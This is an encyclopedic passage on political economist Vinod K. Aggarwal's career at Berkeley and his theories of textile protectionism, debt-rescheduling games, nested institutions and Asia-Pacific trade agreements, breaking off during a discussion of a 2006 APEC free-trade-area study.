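# Vinod K. Aggarwal: His Career and His Work on Trade, Institutions and Technology

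## Education and career at Berkeley

Vinod K. Aggarwal (born 1953) is an American political economist who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1980. He studies how governments bargain over trade, debt and technology, and why the resulting agreements and institutions take the form they do. His first book, *Liberal Protectionism*, was about international limits on trade in textiles and clothing. He later studied the rescheduling of government debt, trade agreements in Asia and Latin America and, most recently, economic competition between governments over advanced technology. He founded and still runs the journal *Business and Politics* and a study center on the Asia-Pacific economies.

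### Basic terms

Aggarwal's field, international political economy, is the study of how politics and power shape trade, finance and investment between states, and how these in turn affect politics and power. An economist studying a tariff, or tax on imports, will usually ask how much it raises prices and who gains. A political economist is more likely to ask which industries lobbied for it, why the government gave in, and how the exporting country could respond.

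Protectionism means shielding domestic producers from foreign competition. Tariffs are the most visible way to do it, but a government can also cap the quantity of an import (a quota), subsidize its own firms, or press an exporting country to limit its sales. In *The Trade War Leaves the Biggest Barriers Standing* (Freedom Frequency, November 2026), the economist Indermit Gill put the average global tariff at close to 50 percent in the 1950s, 5 percent in 2000 and about 2.5 percent in 2017. Nontariff measures, by contrast, applied to about 15 percent of world imports in 2001 and about 90 percent by 2024. Gill treats these measures as protectionism, which is probably too sweeping, since they also include ordinary food-safety and product-safety rules. The 90 percent figure better reflects how much trade governments regulate than how much they block.

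The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was the main international check on protectionism for decades, until its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), took over that role in 1995. According to the WTO's *The GATT years*, 23 governments signed the GATT in October 1947 to secure an early package of 45,000 tariff concessions, covering about a fifth of world trade, while a larger group negotiated the charter of a permanent International Trade Organization. That charter failed because of opposition in the US Congress, and the GATT, which was meant to be provisional, stayed in force for 47 years.

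GATT members lowered tariffs in a series of long negotiating rounds. The cuts agreed in the Tokyo Round (1973–1979) brought the average tariff on industrial products in the nine major industrial markets down to 4.7 percent. But recessions and factory closures kept up the demand for protection, and governments in Western Europe and North America turned to other means, including market-sharing deals with individual competitors. Aggarwal was a graduate student in those years, and this newer kind of protection became his first subject.

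The WTO now has 166 members, which account for more than 95 percent of world trade by the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's count. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes the WTO's work as conducting negotiations, lowering trade barriers and settling disputes.

The GATT is also a standard example of an international regime, a term Aggarwal used throughout his early writing. The usual starting point is the political scientist Stephen Krasner's 1982 definition, reprinted in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, Simmons and Steinberg, 2007). Krasner defined a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about fact, cause and right conduct, such as the belief that freer trade makes countries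 richer. Norms are general standards of rights and obligations, such as the GATT norm against discriminating among trading partners. Rules are specific, such as a ceiling on the tariff for a particular good, and procedures are the prevailing ways of making and carrying out collective decisions, such as the negotiating rounds. Krasner excluded one-off deals and reserved the word for arrangements that outlast a shift in power or interests.

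Industrial policy covers government measures to build up chosen industries or technologies. It overlaps with protectionism, because a tariff can serve both, but a protectionist measure may only keep an existing producer in business, while an industrial policy tries to create capacity that the market has not supplied. In an article that appears in Defense One's *Author Archive*, Aggarwal and his frequent co-author Andrew Reddie argued that the United States needed an industrial policy for cybersecurity, because companies and public agencies could not fend off the steady attacks on their networks without government help. Intervention of this general sort is now common. In September 2026 the economists Emily Blanchard and Robert Johnson, in Freedom Frequency's *Unintended Consequences*, called the argument over whether governments should intervene in trade settled "for better or worse", and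 listed export controls, investment screening, sanctions and subsidies alongside tariffs as tools that political leaders are using.

### Education

In his autobiographical note on the Wilson Center's *Vinod K Aggarwal* page, Aggarwal traces his interest in international relations to a childhood in which he moved from Seattle to Canada, Chile, Peru, Iowa and Rome. He became fascinated by trade policy at the University of Michigan, where he received his BA in 1975, and then earned an MA (1977) and a PhD (1981) from Stanford.

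At Stanford, Aggarwal first worked on the relationship between trade and international conflict. He seems to have changed topics quickly, judging by the notes to his *The unraveling of the Multi-Fiber Arrangement, 1981* (1983). In February 1978 he presented a co-written paper on trade controls at a peace-science conference on campus. By September he was in Geneva, where the GATT had its headquarters, interviewing a Pakistani official whose remarks he later used in his work on textiles. He says he changed topics because he wanted to understand protectionism in different countries and the trade strategies of developing ones.

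Aggarwal's dissertation, "Hanging by a Thread", followed the international arrangements for trade in textiles and clothing from 1950 to 1979. He revised it into *Liberal Protectionism* (1985). Since the early 1960s, governments had run this trade under a negotiated exception to the normal GATT rules, which grew into the Multi-Fiber Arrangement of the 1970s. The arrangement let importing countries restrain goods from developing countries without placing similar restraints on goods from developed ones, which Aggarwal observed was a partial violation of the norm of nondiscrimination. It was also odd that rich importers negotiated common rules for restricting trade, and kept renewing them, when they could have imposed limits on their own or struck separate deals with each exporter.

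In his dissertation, Aggarwal also disagreed with Krasner's definition of regimes, which combined principles, norms, rules and procedures. He thought that combining them complicated the definition for no gain and made cognitive explanations, which start from what officials believe, seem to compete with structural ones, which start from how power is distributed among states. He considered the two complementary. He therefore called the principles and norms the "meta-regime" and kept "regime" for the rules and procedures, so that scholars could ask how shared beliefs shaped the meta-regime and how power shaped the regime.

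In the 1983 article, Aggarwal thanks Robert Keohane, whose theory of why states want regimes he drew on heavily, for guidance and encouragement. Krasner also commented on the article, as did Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of how the distribution of power constrains states, and Alexander George, from whom Aggarwal took the method of process-tracing. Process-tracing means reconstructing from interviews and documents how decision makers arrived at a choice. It depends on access to people and records, which Aggarwal had early in his career. In his notes he cites unnamed US and GATT officials, an internal American position paper, and a confidential record, given to him by one of the negotiators, of a meeting of textile exporters in Bogotá.

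### Posts at Berkeley

Before Berkeley, Aggarwal was a research fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington. He joined Berkeley's political science faculty in 1980, a year before he finished his doctorate, and was still an assistant professor when the textile article came out in 1983.

Aggarwal says his textile research led him to study formal bargaining theory, because trade involves so much negotiation. He wrote several articles using game theory, the mathematical analysis of choices whose results depend on what others choose. His largest work from this period was *Debt Games* (1996), a 600-page book on how governments and their creditors renegotiate debt. In the same year he created the Berkeley APEC Study Center, named for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and returned to studying trade.

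Aggarwal has steadily trained graduate students at Berkeley. Academic Tree's *Vinod K. Aggarwal*, a crowd-sourced record of who trained whom, lists eleven doctoral students, including Stephan Haggard, Thomas Oatley and David Kang, who all became established scholars of international politics or political economy. The record is neither complete nor authoritative, but other evidence supports the link to Haggard. He and Aggarwal wrote a chapter together on the politics of protection in the American textile industry, published in 1983, the year of Haggard's Berkeley dissertation on newly industrializing countries.

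Aggarwal is now Distinguished Professor in the Travers Department of Political Science and holds the Alann P. Bedford Endowed Chair there, according to *Vinod Aggarwal*, his biography at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC). He seems to have received the chair fairly late, since the title page of Aggarwal (2020), *Toward a Bipolar Economic Order*, a June 2020 memo on American trade strategy, lists him as Travers Family Senior Faculty Fellow and doesn't mention the chair. Lawfare's *Vinod K. Aggarwal* gives the chair's field as Asian Studies, which fits the regional turn his research took in the 1990s. He teaches international relations and international political economy to undergraduates and graduate students.

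He is also an affiliated professor at the Haas School of Business, which means that he teaches there while political science remains his home department. An earlier version of IGCC's *Vinod Aggarwal* places him in the school's Business and Public Policy group. The affiliation has visibly influenced his writing. He says that he founded *Business and Politics* because he was teaching in both places, and between 2001 and 2003 he published three volumes, under the title *Winning in Asia*, on the market and nonmarket strategies of European, Japanese and American firms. Nonmarket strategy is how a company deals with governments, regulators and others who are neither its customers nor its competitors.

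From 1991 to 1994 he chaired Political Economy of Industrial Societies, an interdisciplinary undergraduate program at Berkeley now called Political Economy. According to a Federalist Society biography, he is also a fellow of the Public Law and Policy Program at Berkeley Law, which the law professor and former Justice Department official John Yoo supervises. As a senior fellow at IGCC, which works on international security across the University of California's campuses, he currently studies industrial policy and the competition between states over high technology. He edited *The Oxford Handbook of Geoeconomics and Economic Statecraft* (2025) with Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defense and technology policy.

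### Teaching awards, fellowships and advisory work

Aggarwal won the business school's Cheit Award for PhD teaching in 1997, was first runner-up for MBA teaching in 2003, and won the MBA award in 2005. According to MetroMBA's *UC Berkeley Students Award Faculty and Graduate Instructors Cheit Teaching Awards*, students make the nominations and a student panel picks the winners. The awards are therefore evidence that students valued his teaching in both doctoral seminars and MBA courses, which call for rather different approaches.

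Aggarwal's visiting posts have mostly been in Europe and Asia. He taught at the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva in 1988 and 1989, during the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiation that produced the WTO. In 1990 he was a special adviser on negotiations to the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), which deals with the trade of developing countries. He later held appointments at the business school INSEAD, Bocconi University in Milan, and Yonsei and Chung-Ang universities in Seoul.

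Aggarwal's research fellowships included a year at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington (2003–04). The United States was then opening trade by several routes at once. It could act alone (unilaterally), with one partner (bilaterally), with a small group (minilaterally), or with the whole WTO membership (multilaterally). Aggarwal asked which government agencies, companies and nongovernmental groups were pushing for each route, how other states would respond, and whether a trading order could stay stable when its largest member used all of them. WTO members had launched a new round of talks at Doha in 2001, but he had considered the system fragile since their failed meeting in Seattle in 1999.

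He has also advised governments, international organizations and companies. Asia Global Institute's *Vinod Aggarwal*, a speaker biography from the University of Hong Kong, lists as clients the governments of Mexico and Malaysia, the US Departments of Commerce, Defense and State, the WTO, the World Bank and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, along with companies such as Cisco, Qualcomm, Merck and Nestlé, which he advised on strategy, trade policy and international negotiations. The list does not describe his advice or what the clients did with it, so it is much better evidence of his access to policymakers and executives than of his influence on them.

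His longest commercial tie is to Frost & Sullivan, a consulting firm that advises companies and governments on growth. The firm announced his appointment as Chief Economist, after more than two decades of collaboration, in an August 3 release, *Renowned economist to lead global initiatives addressing industrial policy, economic statecraft* (2026). The older biography from the Asia Global Institute already lists that title. Although the release's headline calls him an economist, his chair and doctoral work are in political science. He is to lead the firm's efforts to help governments, companies and investors deal with industrial policy, economic statecraft and nonmarket strategy, work close to his academic research.

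## Theories of trade protection, debt bargaining and institutional design

Aggarwal developed his main theories in *Liberal Protectionism* (1985), *Debt Games* (1996) and *Institutional Designs for a Complex World* (1998), which is about how international institutions fit together. In each, he starts from the positions of the parties to a negotiation and tries to explain the agreement they reached.

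### Textile quotas and *Liberal Protectionism*

The textile quotas began as a deal between the United States and Japan. From 1956, a federal pricing policy made American cotton more expensive at home than abroad, so foreign mills could buy it cheaply and sell it back as cloth. President Dwight Eisenhower responded with a five-year limit, starting in 1957, on cotton textiles from Japan, which supplied more than 60 percent of American imports of these goods, as Grennes (1989) recounts in *The Multifiber Arrangement and the Management of International Textile Trade*. Imports from other countries then grew, and European producers also demanded protection. Importing and exporting governments agreed on a Short-Term Arrangement for cotton textiles in July 1961 and a Long-Term Arrangement in February 1962. As wool and synthetic fibers became more important, they negotiated the broader Multi-Fiber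 Arrangement (MFA) in December 1973 and renewed it in 1977, 1981 and 1986.

Under the MFA, an importing government negotiated a quota with each supplier, product by product, within limits that all members had accepted. In the early versions, quotas had to grow by at least 6 percent a year, and exporters could shift unused allowances between products and between years. Governments justified quotas by citing "market disruption", which meant roughly that cheap imports were hurting a domestic industry. Grennes, an economist who opposed the arrangement, objected that the term was vague enough to justify restricting any trade. The GATT already had a safeguard clause for sudden harm from imports. Unlike the MFA, it required governments to restrict all suppliers alike, to do so only temporarily, and to compensate them with concessions on other goods.

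Aggarwal interviewed more than a hundred specialists in seven countries to find out why governments adopted common rules, according to Bélanger's (1987) review of the book in *Études internationales*.

Part of Aggarwal's answer is that governments wanted to protect the GATT. If importers had openly broken its rules by imposing textile quotas, other industries could have asked for the same treatment, whereas a negotiated exception limited the damage to one sector. Aggarwal describes the textile regime as nested in the GATT, meaning that governments fitted a narrow agreement inside a broader one and tried to keep the two consistent. Trade was in turn nested in Cold War security politics. *Nested Institutions*, a survey by Blavoukos and Bourantonis of later research on the idea, cites his finding that the United States made concessions to Japan on textiles to serve these wider interests.

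Governments also wanted some control over one another. In 1966 Britain tried to justify an overall ceiling on its textile imports under the Long-Term Arrangement, but the committee overseeing it ruled that this was not allowed. Aggarwal's study of the 1981 renewal found that exporters had their own reasons to keep common rules. Many developing countries feared that without the MFA they would have to negotiate with the European Economic Community (EEC) one at a time, and that such a large buyer would get much better terms than it could in a forum of nearly a hundred countries. Separate deals would also have let importers treat one developing country worse than another, which the MFA did not permit. Exporters also received some financial compensation, because a quota raises prices in the importing country and, as Grennes points out, foreign suppliers collect the difference, which under a tariff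 would go to the importing government.

Aggarwal's last reason is that common rules make it easier to gather information and organize negotiations, since governments do not have to renegotiate the basic terms with every partner. The United States had a more specific motive, because US law let the government restrict imports from countries that refused to accept limits, but only while a multilateral accord was in force.

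To explain what kind of regime governments got, Aggarwal separates a regime's strength (how tightly its rules bind) from its nature (how open or protectionist its aims are) and its scope (how many products it covers). He argues that a regime is stronger when power is unequal, because a dominant state is more willing and able to maintain it. Nature and scope depend on how intense trade competition is and on how far officials agree about the problem and its links to other issues. In this scheme a dominant power could just as well maintain a strong protectionist regime, which corrected the claim of hegemonic stability theory that a dominant power tends to produce an open trading order.

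Aggarwal used the 1981 renewal to test the scheme because the MFA became both weaker and more protectionist. Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan supplied 62 percent of US apparel imports in 1980, and an American white paper called for reducing their freedom to shift quotas between products and years. The renewed arrangement also included what Bélanger describes as a "surge clause", which protected importers against sudden growth in imports of the most sensitive goods. Aggarwal attributes the MFA's weakening to a change in the distribution of power, and its greater protectionism largely to growing competition from newly industrializing countries.

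Finger and Harrison (1994), in *The MFA Paradox*, offer a rival account based on US domestic politics. They trace the textile industry's political strength to its importance in the southern states and to the power of southern members of Congress in the 1960s. They find that the strongest resistance to protection came from the foreign-policy interests of the executive branch. This fits Aggarwal's theory, since he would expect a government whose trade policy is nested in its security policy to resist quotas for diplomatic reasons. Aggarwal also considered domestic politics. His 1983 article covers pressure groups and the EEC's quarrels with its member states, and Bélanger notes that in the book he calls international structure a necessary but not a sufficient explanation. Domestic politics probably explains the demand for protection better, but Aggarwal's account is more useful for explaining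 why the exporters signed.

Bélanger thought that Aggarwal gave too much space to the industrialized countries and too little to the Eastern bloc and developing countries, especially the newly industrializing ones. Aggarwal had partly answered this in a note to the 1983 article, where he limited his discussion of domestic politics to the key actors and said that the Eastern bloc and some developing countries had played only minor roles in the 1981 talks. That defense seems fair for the Eastern bloc but is weaker for Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, whose exports the importers most wanted to limit.

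### Meta-regime and regime in the textile case

The textile arrangements also show why it was useful for Aggarwal to separate the meta-regime (principles and norms) from the regime (rules and procedures). When governments adopted the cotton arrangements of 1961 and 1962, they changed a norm by accepting discrimination against developing countries' textiles. When they replaced these arrangements with the MFA, they rewrote the rules to cover more fibers but, as Bélanger observes, largely kept the norms. The dispute in 1981 was again mostly about rules, such as growth rates and the freedom to shift quotas. In Aggarwal's scheme, shared beliefs should explain the change of 1961–62, and power and competition should explain the later changes.

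In *The GATT and the Regulation of Trade Barriers*, Finlayson and Zacher (1981) grouped norms, rules and decision-making mechanisms together as the "GATT regime" rather than dividing them as Aggarwal did. Krasner, however, had already drawn a similar line within his own definition, treating a change in rules as a change within a regime and a change in principles or norms as a change of the regime itself. Aggarwal's distinction was therefore less new than his terms. He added the proposal that meta-regimes and regimes have different causes, but in the 1983 article he tested only the half about regimes. Mark Zacher nevertheless praised *Liberal Protectionism* as an original contribution to the literature on regimes.

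### From containing protection to organizing it

Aggarwal concluded that regimes governments create to counter protectionism may end up organizing it, and that what happened in textiles could happen in other industries. There was good evidence that it had happened in textiles. According to Grennes, each MFA was more permissive about quotas than the one before, and by the late 1980s the United States had imposed a quota on cotton diapers, although the American industry consisted of 60 workers at one plant. Grennes cites an estimate that in 1986 tariffs and quotas together gave protection equivalent to a tariff of 28 percent on textiles and 53 percent on apparel. Philip Trezise, a former US diplomat, wrote in his endorsement of the book that the textile regime had become "the leading example of illiberal protectionism".

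But imports kept growing. Their share of the American apparel market by volume rose from about 28 percent in 1973 to 48 percent in 1985, and nearly all of the increase came after 1981, under the most restrictive version of the arrangement yet. A strong dollar was one cause. Suppliers outside the quotas also sold more, and Matt (2006), in *The Evolution and Demise of the Multi-Fibre Arrangement*, adds that exporters got around their quotas by shipping goods through third countries.

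Aggarwal was cautious about the future of the textile regime, which he thought depended on whether the United States and the EEC were willing to compromise. Bélanger agreed with his caution but found his five pages on recent developments too few. Governments eventually dismantled the regime. The MFA ended on January 1, 1995, as a condition of setting up the WTO, and the last quotas were gone by 2005, according to the trade publication Fibre2Fashion. The slide into organized protection was therefore reversible, although the return to ordinary trade rules came more than four decades after the first limits on Japan.

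### *Debt Games*

In *Debt Games*, Aggarwal (1996) set out to explain why the results of debt rescheduling vary so much. A government that cannot pay its foreign debts on time usually tries to reschedule them by negotiating new terms. Some debtors make painful economic adjustments, such as cutting spending, while others make almost none. Lenders sometimes write off part of the debt, and creditor governments and international organizations sometimes intervene.

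Aggarwal's work on debt bargaining covers loans from as early as the 1820s. His chapter *Guano makes the world go 'round* discusses Peru's first loan, which its agents arranged in London in 1822. The loan was for £1.2 million, but the government received only £700,000, partly because investors doubted that Peru would win its independence. Mexico borrowed in London in 1824 and 1825 and stopped paying in 1827, when the bankers' reserve funds ran out. In *The intersection of high and low politics*, his chapter on early Mexican debt, he counts this as the first breach in a 60-year sequence of suspensions and new payment schemes.

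Aggarwal models each debt rescheduling as a game between the debtor and its lenders. Game theory can identify the likely outcome only if the analyst already knows the payoffs, meaning how much each side values every possible result. In *A situational theory of payoffs and intervention decisions*, he warns readers not to be misled by the word "theory" in "game theory" and presents his own theory, which is meant to supply the payoffs. He uses a simple utility equation to describe how a party judges a policy in view of its competing goals. The weight it puts on each goal depends on its "individual situation", a particular combination of political and economic bargaining resources. He then solves the game and compares the predicted outcome with the historical one. If a party's situation changes, its payoffs change too, and he analyzes the next stage as a new game.

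Peru's debt bargaining in the 1980s is a good example, which *The politics of confrontation* (Aggarwal, 1996) divides into four periods. The first ran from March to June 1983 and ended with the banks agreeing to a very large loan. The game changed as Peru became less stable. In August, President Fernando Belaúnde Terry quietly stopped paying but kept negotiating, promising adjustment that he did not deliver. Peru still obtained a major rescheduling in February 1984. Alan García Pérez, who became president in July 1985, was openly defiant. He suspended payments to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and declared that Peru would pay commercial banks no more than 10 percent of its export earnings.

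A small game shows how changes in the parties' situations can produce such shifts. The numbers are illustrative and are not Aggarwal's own. Suppose the debtor chooses whether to adjust, and the lenders choose either to lend (or reschedule) or to hold out. The debtor wants good standing with lenders (*S*) and political support at home (*P*). Its payoff is *wS* + (1 − *w*)*P*, where *w* is the weight it puts on *S*. A secure government might have a *w* of 0.7 and an insecure one a *w* of 0.3.

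| Debtor, lenders | *S* | *P* | Debtor's payoff, *w* = 0.7 | Debtor's payoff, *w* = 0.3 | Lenders' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust, lend | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| Adjust, hold out | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Don't adjust, lend | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Don't adjust, hold out | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 |

The secure government does better by adjusting whatever the lenders do (3.4 against 2.6, or 2.1 against 0.9). The lenders prefer to lend, so the two sides reach an agreement, roughly as in June 1983. The insecure government does better by not adjusting, whatever the lenders do. The lenders still lend, because they get 2 rather than 1, and the result resembles Belaúnde's quiet moratorium. If the banks have set money aside against losses and worry that larger debtors will copy Peru, those two payoffs might swap. The banks would then refuse to lend, and the game would end in a confrontation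 more like García's. Both sides would be better off with adjustment and new lending, which would give the debtor 2.6 instead of 2.1 and the lenders 4 instead of 2, but the debtor would break such a deal as soon as it had the money.

Economists modeling debt negotiations in the same period reached rather different results. In *Sovereign-debt Renegotiations*, published in 1990, the debtor repays to improve its credit standing, and the creditor's threat of penalties has no effect because it is not credible. Every equilibrium in the model is efficient, meaning neither side could do better without the other doing worse, and the creditor takes all the gains. Aggarwal's approach is less elegant, but it leaves more room for domestic politics and so for the variation he wanted to explain.

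He applied the model to 61 reschedulings, covering all those of Mexico and Peru over about 170 years and those of Argentina and Brazil between 1982 and 1994. It accounted for the outcome in 84 percent of them. He was right to include every Mexican and Peruvian case, since this kept him from choosing only the ones that suited his theory. But the cases are not independent, as they come from just four countries, all in Latin America. The 84 percent is also hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess, such as always predicting the most common outcome, would have been right.

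The political scientist Duncan Snidal, in an endorsement on the publisher's page, praised the book's "impressive level of postdiction". The word is apt because Aggarwal assigned the payoffs to negotiations whose results were already known, which is an easier test than forecasting, however careful he was. Snidal also credited him with being candid about the limits of his assumptions. Robert Keohane, who had guided Aggarwal's earlier work on textiles and so was hardly a detached judge, called the study ambitious and enlightening. Cédric Dupont (1997), of the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva, found the book well balanced but thought that one could strike a different balance between theoretical complexity and ease of application. This mild reservation concerns the central choice in the book. A richer model might capture more of each negotiation but would be very difficult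 to apply consistently from the 1820s to the 1990s.

### *Institutional Designs for a Complex World*

Aggarwal returned to nesting in an edited volume from Cornell University Press. *Institutional Designs for a Complex World* (1998) examines what governments do when they want new rules in a field that already has institutions. They can modify an existing institution, or create a new one and decide how it should relate to the old. Modification avoids starting again, but it needs the consent of members who may prefer the existing arrangements. The founders of a new institution have more freedom to choose its members and rules, but it may conflict with commitments they have already made.

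A new institution can be nested in a broader one, as the textile regime was in the GATT, or it can run parallel to it and handle a separate but related task. Blavoukos and Bourantonis cite the WTO and the IMF as parallel institutions, since one deals with trade and the other with monetary affairs. By their account, Aggarwal expects governments to choose nesting when the narrower issue matters relatively little to them, and a parallel institution, which is better insulated, when it matters a lot.

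In the volume, the political scientist Steven Weber tests the value of nesting using the European Monetary System, under which governments kept their exchange rates within agreed bands. The system came close to collapse in 1992 and 1993. France and Germany could have let their currencies float or moved quickly to a monetary union of their own, and some of these options might have served them better in the short term. Weber argues that they cooperated to save the system because it was nested in the wider process of European integration, and its failure would have endangered the Maastricht Treaty and the planned monetary union.

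The case supports the claim that nesting can stabilize an institution, but it does not fit well with the rule about importance. Exchange rates mattered a great deal to France and Germany, yet the monetary system was deeply nested. Textiles also mattered to the US Congress. The rule works better if importance is relative, so that a government may care a lot about textiles but even more about the GATT.

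Nesting can also be incomplete. Blavoukos and Bourantonis explain that under full nesting, the two sets of rules are entirely consistent, and a departure from the broader rules is a violation. The textile regime, Aggarwal's leading example, was not fully nested because its quotas were an exception to the GATT's basic rules. Where nobody has clear authority to decide which agreement prevails, governments can take a dispute to whichever forum suits them. Karen Alter and Sophie Meunier found this in the transatlantic dispute over bananas. The European Union had to reconcile its single market with promises to former colonies and with its GATT obligations to other developing countries. It took four years to agree on a common import regime, which Latin American producers and the United States then challenged under WTO rules, while other parties turned to national courts and the European Court of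 Justice.

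## The Berkeley APEC Study Center and the journal Business and Politics

In the mid-1990s Aggarwal turned to the Asia-Pacific, where governments had few common institutions and would soon sign dozens of overlapping trade agreements. He studied the region from his new research center, the Berkeley APEC Study Center, and a few years later he started *Business and Politics*, a journal on the dealings between companies and governments.

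### APEC and its study centers

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), founded in 1989, is a forum, not a trade agreement. Its 21 members are called economies rather than states because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part. Together they produce over 60 percent of world output, according to the *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of Columbia University's APEC Study Center. They decide by consensus, and their commitments are voluntary. In 1994 they set a goal of free trade and investment in the region, by 2010 for the developed members and 2020 for the rest. But APEC has none of the usual means of enforcement, as the US Congressional Research Service (2007) pointed out. Members' average tariffs have still fallen from 17 percent in 1989 to about 5.3 percent. It is hard to say how much APEC contributed to this, since many members were also cutting tariffs under the GATT and the WTO.

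APEC's leaders first met near Seattle in 1993, where they endorsed President Bill Clinton's Leaders' Education Initiative. The initiative called on universities around the Pacific to work together on policy research and to build a regional network through exchanges and conferences. The State Department then asked American universities to set up study centers. Columbia did so in 1994, and Berkeley opened its center in October 1996 with Aggarwal as director.

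The Berkeley center runs research projects and conferences, and Aggarwal and his colleagues have turned many of these into edited books. In most other APEC economies the government pays for the study center, but Berkeley's has relied at least partly on donors. In a December 2009 blog post, the Berkeley APEC Study Center (2009) thanked the Japan Foundation's Center for Global Partnership, the East-West Center in Honolulu and a family foundation, among others. Student research assistants wrote most of the blog that autumn. One of them, Peter Volberding, argued that the vague statements from APEC's Singapore summit mattered less than the private meetings around it. Aggarwal had taken a similar view, writing with Elaine Kwei that APEC was useful for bringing leaders together regularly, setting new agendas and easing the practical side of trade.

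Aggarwal is a former chair of the US Consortium of APEC Study Centers, according to Claremont McKenna College. The consortium seems to have shrunk. *Consortia of APEC Study Centers*, an older membership list from Columbia University's APEC Study Center, included the University of California at San Diego. Columbia now counts five American centers as active (its own and those at Berkeley, Brandeis, Hawaii and Buffalo), and San Diego is not among them. In April 2026 the Berkeley center co-sponsored *The Race to Resilience*, a two-day conference on companies, statecraft and strategic competition at the University of Hawaii's Shidler College of Business.

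### Classifying trade agreements

Aggarwal complained that scholars used the term "regional agreement" for arrangements as different as APEC, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and a worldwide deal on a single industry. In his chapter of *An APEC Trade Agenda*, a 2006 study by Morrison, Bergsten and colleagues, he sorted trade measures by how many products they cover and how many parties they involve, from unilateral to multilateral.

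| Parties | One or a few products | Many products |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Britain's Corn Laws (1815) and their repeal (1846) | US Smoot-Hawley Tariff (1930) |
| Bilateral | US–Canada auto agreement (1965) | US–Singapore free trade agreement (2004) |
| Minilateral | European Coal and Steel Community (1951) | NAFTA (1993), TPP, RCEP |
| Multilateral | Multi-Fiber Arrangement, Information Technology Agreement (1997) | GATT (1947), WTO (1995) |

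In *Dr. Aggarwal on the Rise of New Economic Statecraft*, an interview with a student journalist, Kim (2026), Aggarwal described two agreements that came after the chapter as minilateral. One was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), an agreement among Pacific countries that the United States promoted and then abandoned. The other was the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which joins the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) with China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

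Aggarwal also asked whether the parties are neighbors, whether the measure opens or closes markets, and how strong the arrangement is. He left strength out of his table to keep it simple. As a result, APEC shares a cell with the binding free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic, even though he told Kim that APEC is "not even really a trade agreement".

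His edited books deal with particular parts of this scheme. He and Edward Fogarty, his co-editor on *EU Trade Strategies* (2004), divided agreements that span continents into three types. An agreement is purely interregional if two trading blocs negotiate as blocs, as the European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur were then doing. It is a hybrid if only one side negotiates as a bloc, and transregional if every country joins separately, as in APEC. The difference matters for Latin America, the subject of another of the books, *The Strategic Dynamics of Latin American Trade*. Brazil and Argentina dealt with Europe through Mercosur, while Chile, Mexico and Peru each joined APEC on their own.

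*Bilateral Trade Arrangements in the Asia-Pacific* (2006), which Aggarwal edited with the Japanese economist Shujiro Urata, covers the trade deals that were then multiplying in Asia. Governments sometimes signed such deals for reasons other than trade. In his chapter of the APEC study, Aggarwal described Japan's agreement with Singapore and South Korea's agreement with Chile as largely practice for broader negotiations, and the US agreements with Israel and Jordan as mainly political.

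### When smaller deals help or hurt the WTO

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether smaller trade agreements were "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for the world trading system. Drawing on his theory of nesting, Aggarwal argued that a smaller agreement can reinforce the WTO if its rules are consistent with the WTO's. He also considered domestic lobbying, and concluded that a deal to protect one industry can do less harm to free trade than a deal to open one to trade.

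Suppose, using invented numbers, that technology firms, banks and farm exporters can each deliver 20 votes in Congress for a broad trade agreement, and that textile and steel producers can each deliver 25 against it. The agreement passes by 60 to 50. If the president first gives the textile producers quotas to end their opposition, it passes by 60 to 25. But if the technology firms get a separate agreement that opens foreign markets to them, they may stop lobbying for the broad one, which then fails by 40 to 50.

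Aggarwal saw President John F. Kennedy's textile quotas as a way of buying off an opponent of free trade, which helped make the Kennedy Round of GATT tariff cuts possible. In his view, the agreements on information technology, telecommunications and financial services of the late 1990s made the next round harder, because they had already satisfied some of the strongest supporters of free trade. The economist Laura Tyson, who judged the same three agreements by what they achieved in their own industries, saw them as a promising alternative to huge rounds in which every WTO member bargains over everything.

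There is some evidence for his view. Peter Mandelson, the EU trade commissioner, complained that business had done too little to counter the farm lobbies in the WTO's Doha Round. But Aggarwal does not show that technology firms or banks lobbied less because they already had what they wanted. He also attributes the weaker support to the end of the Cold War, after which presidents could no longer defend trade concessions as a way of holding an alliance together.

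His case against bilateral deals is better documented. By 2006 the agreements the United States had signed, apart from NAFTA, covered little more than 10 percent of its exports. Such small deals gave most companies little reason to lobby but still provoked determined opponents. The House of Representatives passed the Central American agreement in 2005 by 217 votes to 215, over opposition from textile producers, sugar companies and unions. Bilateral deals also spread by imitation. At the end of 2001 only six of the WTO's 144 members, among them China, Japan and South Korea, had no preferential trade agreement, and they soon began to negotiate their own. But a few bilateral deals are evidently compatible with a global one, since the United States signed a free trade agreement with Canada in the middle of the Uruguay Round, which still ended successfully in 1993.

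Aggarwal has since become more pessimistic. He told Kim he expects a patchwork of agreements that may not fit together, with less attention to the WTO. In a recent talk at Middlebury, *Institutional Design for a World of New Economic Statecraft*, he used the same classification to compare ways of restraining governments that intervene in trade and investment for foreign-policy reasons.

### The 2006 forecast of an Asia-Pacific free trade area

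The APEC study was about a proposal for a free trade area of all 21 members. APEC's business advisory council had asked governments in 2004 to examine the idea and, when they didn't, arranged the study itself. The economist C. Fred Bergsten argued in favor, saying that the free trade area would be the largest single liberalization of trade in history and would absorb Asia's many overlapping bilateral deals. He also thought that the prospect of it could frighten the Europeans into reviving the Doha Round, and that if the round was not revived, the free trade area would be the best "Plan B".

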